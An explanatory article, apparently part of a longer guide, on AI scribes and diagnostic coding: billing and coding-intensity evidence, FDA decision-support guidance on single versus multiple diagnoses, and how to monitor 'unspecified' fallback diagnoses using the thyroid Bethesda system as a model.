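In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted a scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who did not. Adopters billed slightly more, worth about $3,044 per doctor a year, and saw 0.8 more patients a week. Insurers denied the same share of claims as before. The study did not separate claims with unspecified codes, so it doesn't show whether such codes lead to denials. The financial gain may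 be larger elsewhere. In *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, Bruce (2026) reports on a review by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system took in $1,004 more per provider each month, about four times the San Francisco gain.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimates in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that more intensive coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. Its main example is anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Hospital AI billing tools may be driving up healthcare costs by billions*, that diagnosis rose from about 4% of maternity patients to more than 12% in under three years at the hospitals where recorded complexity grew fastest. The insurers found little sign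 of matching treatment.

That is a reason for suspicion, but the hospitals in the comparison were chosen for their rising complexity, not their use of AI, so some codes were bound to rise there. The insurers also have money at stake, as do the hospitals and software companies that dispute their figures. In *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, LaPointe (2026) reports that the companies blame the billing system, not AI.

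There is also a good case for specific codes. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, told its news service that many AI tools find conditions that were already in the record but that doctors had not documented properly. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) says that changes in the coding rules have also produced more specific diagnoses. Dai and colleagues think fuller records could lead to earlier treatment of chronic illness.

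Vague labels also hinder research. Fairburn and colleagues noted in 2007 that almost nothing was known about how eating disorder NOS developed or responded to treatment, although it was the most common diagnosis in eating disorder clinics. A hospital that codes every case of depression as unspecified can't tell whether its severely ill patients are getting better.

The extra detail should come from the patient, but few people have checked whether it does. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. Some tools keep no recording, so nobody can compare the note with the visit. Dai and colleagues recommend randomly auditing recordings against signed notes and switching off any feature that automatically accepts suggested diagnoses.

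A builder can also keep payment rates out of the model's prompt and log the finding that supports each change from an unspecified code to a specific one. If "moderate" severity codes become much more common after a change in payment while questionnaire scores stay the same, someone should review the charts that received those codes.

### One diagnosis or several under FDA guidance

The form of an answer can also affect how American regulators treat the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains which software qualifies. The agency's slides on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), list four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work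 from ordinary medical information, must offer recommendations to a health professional, and must let that person check the reasons independently.

The FDA counts a list of possible diagnoses, ranked or not, as a recommendation, but not a single specific diagnosis, so software that gives a single specific diagnosis is a device. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

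| Output | Treatment under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Several possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results | Exempt, if the software meets the other conditions |
| One diagnosis, with the alternatives highly improbable | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| One diagnosis, with other plausible ones left out | A device under FDA oversight |
| A definitive diagnosis from a scan | A device under FDA oversight |
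| An alarm for sepsis | A device under FDA oversight, partly because the decision is urgent |

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that the guidance doesn't define how a developer should judge whether only one option is appropriate. A calibrated probability would be sensible evidence, but the FDA has not set a cut-off.

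An unspecified diagnosis fits this scheme awkwardly because a label such as "Depressive disorder, unspecified" is a single output that leaves several specific diagnoses possible. A cautious developer would show the diagnostic family, the specific diagnoses still possible, and the fact that would distinguish them. This also fits the condition about independent checking, since the FDA recommends that the output include relevant "knowns/unknowns". The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot that gives patients the same list does not qualify.

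### Thyroid samples as a model for monitoring

To check whether a fallback answer is working, a developer can borrow from the laboratories that examine thyroid lumps. A doctor draws cells from the lump with a fine needle, and a pathologist assigns the sample to one of the six categories of the Bethesda system. *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* lists them: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance, follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy, and malignant. "Nondiagnostic" means that the sample failed. "Atypia of undetermined significance" means that the sample was readable but the cells were neither clearly harmless nor clearly suspicious.

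The 2017 edition gave that second label an expected cancer risk of 10% to 30%, according to *Surgical Outcome and Malignant Risk Factors in Patients With Thyroid Nodule*. The Bethesda system also links the label to next steps, such as another needle sample or a genetic test, and advises laboratories to use it for no more than about 10% of samples. A limit is useful because laboratories tend to classify more cases as uncertain when they have an official category for doubt. Use of this label rose significantly after the Bethesda system was introduced, according to the same paper.

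The published risk has been hard to confirm. Recent studies cited in that paper found cancer in 31.2% to 46.5% of such lumps. *Risk Stratification of Thyroid Nodules with Bethesda III Category* shows one reason why figures differ. Of 463 lumps in the category, surgeons removed 167, and 46 of those (27.6%) were cancerous. Nobody knows how many of the other 296 were cancerous. If none were, the risk for the whole category was 9.9%. Surgeons presumably removed the more worrying lumps, so the true figure is probably between 9.9% and 27.6%.

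*Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance* reports that use of the category and its cancer risk also vary several-fold between centres. The *2023 European Thyroid Association Clinical Practice Guidelines for thyroid nodule management* therefore advise calculating the risk locally. A diagnostic model needs the same local figures for each of its fallback answers.

In an invented example, a model answers "depressive disorder, unspecified" for 200 patients, and the clinic looks at their records six months later.

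| Result after six months | Patients |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as a specific depressive disorder | 70 |
| Changed to another disorder | 20, including 8 with bipolar disorder |
| Dropped, no disorder | 10 |
| Reviewed and still open | 20 |
| Never reviewed | 80 |

Among the 120 reviewed patients, the diagnostic family was wrong for 30, or 25%. The 80 unreviewed patients may differ from them, just as the lumps that surgeons left in place may differ from those they removed. The clinic could contact a random 20 of the unreviewed patients. If the diagnostic family was wrong for 8 of those 20, the estimate for all 80 would be 32, bringing the total to 62 of 200, or 31%. The 8 people with bipolar disorder are cases of missed diagnosis as well as overdiagnosis of depression. They should be counted separately because antidepressants alone may be the wrong treatment for them.

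Patients who got only a symptom code or an abstention need the same follow-up. Some will have developed their illness afterward, so a clinician has to read the old record before calling a case a missed diagnosis.

| Measure | Compare by | What a high figure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are fallbacks | Condition, site, patient group, model version | Poor records, a list of answers that is too short, or an overcautious model |
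| Reviews past their date | Site | Nobody is responsible for them |
| Fallbacks later changed or dropped | Fallback code | The model names a family too readily |
| Disorders found after a symptom code or abstention | Condition, patient group | Missed diagnoses |
| Specific codes added without a new finding | Site, insurer | Guessing or payment pressure |
| Doubt lost in summaries | Type of document | A faulty summary prompt |

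Suppose the model falls back to an unspecified diagnosis for 10% of patients at one clinic and 25% at another. The second clinic's intake form might have no question about past mania, in which case the clinic needs to fix the form rather than the model. A higher rate among patients who need an interpreter might mean that their notes are shorter. To tell whether the records lack information or the model abstains too often, experts can judge a sample of records from each group and calculate under- and over-abstention separately. Comparing small groups requires waiting for more data, since 10% and 25% of 20 patients are only two and five people.

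A builder can then set an expected range for the rate of each fallback answer, as the Bethesda system does, and adjust it once local results come in. A rate below the range also needs checking, because a model can lower its rate by guessing, which would produce more wrong specific diagnoses. Thyroid laboratories, by contrast, have reduced their uncertain results through better criteria and genetic tests, which add information.
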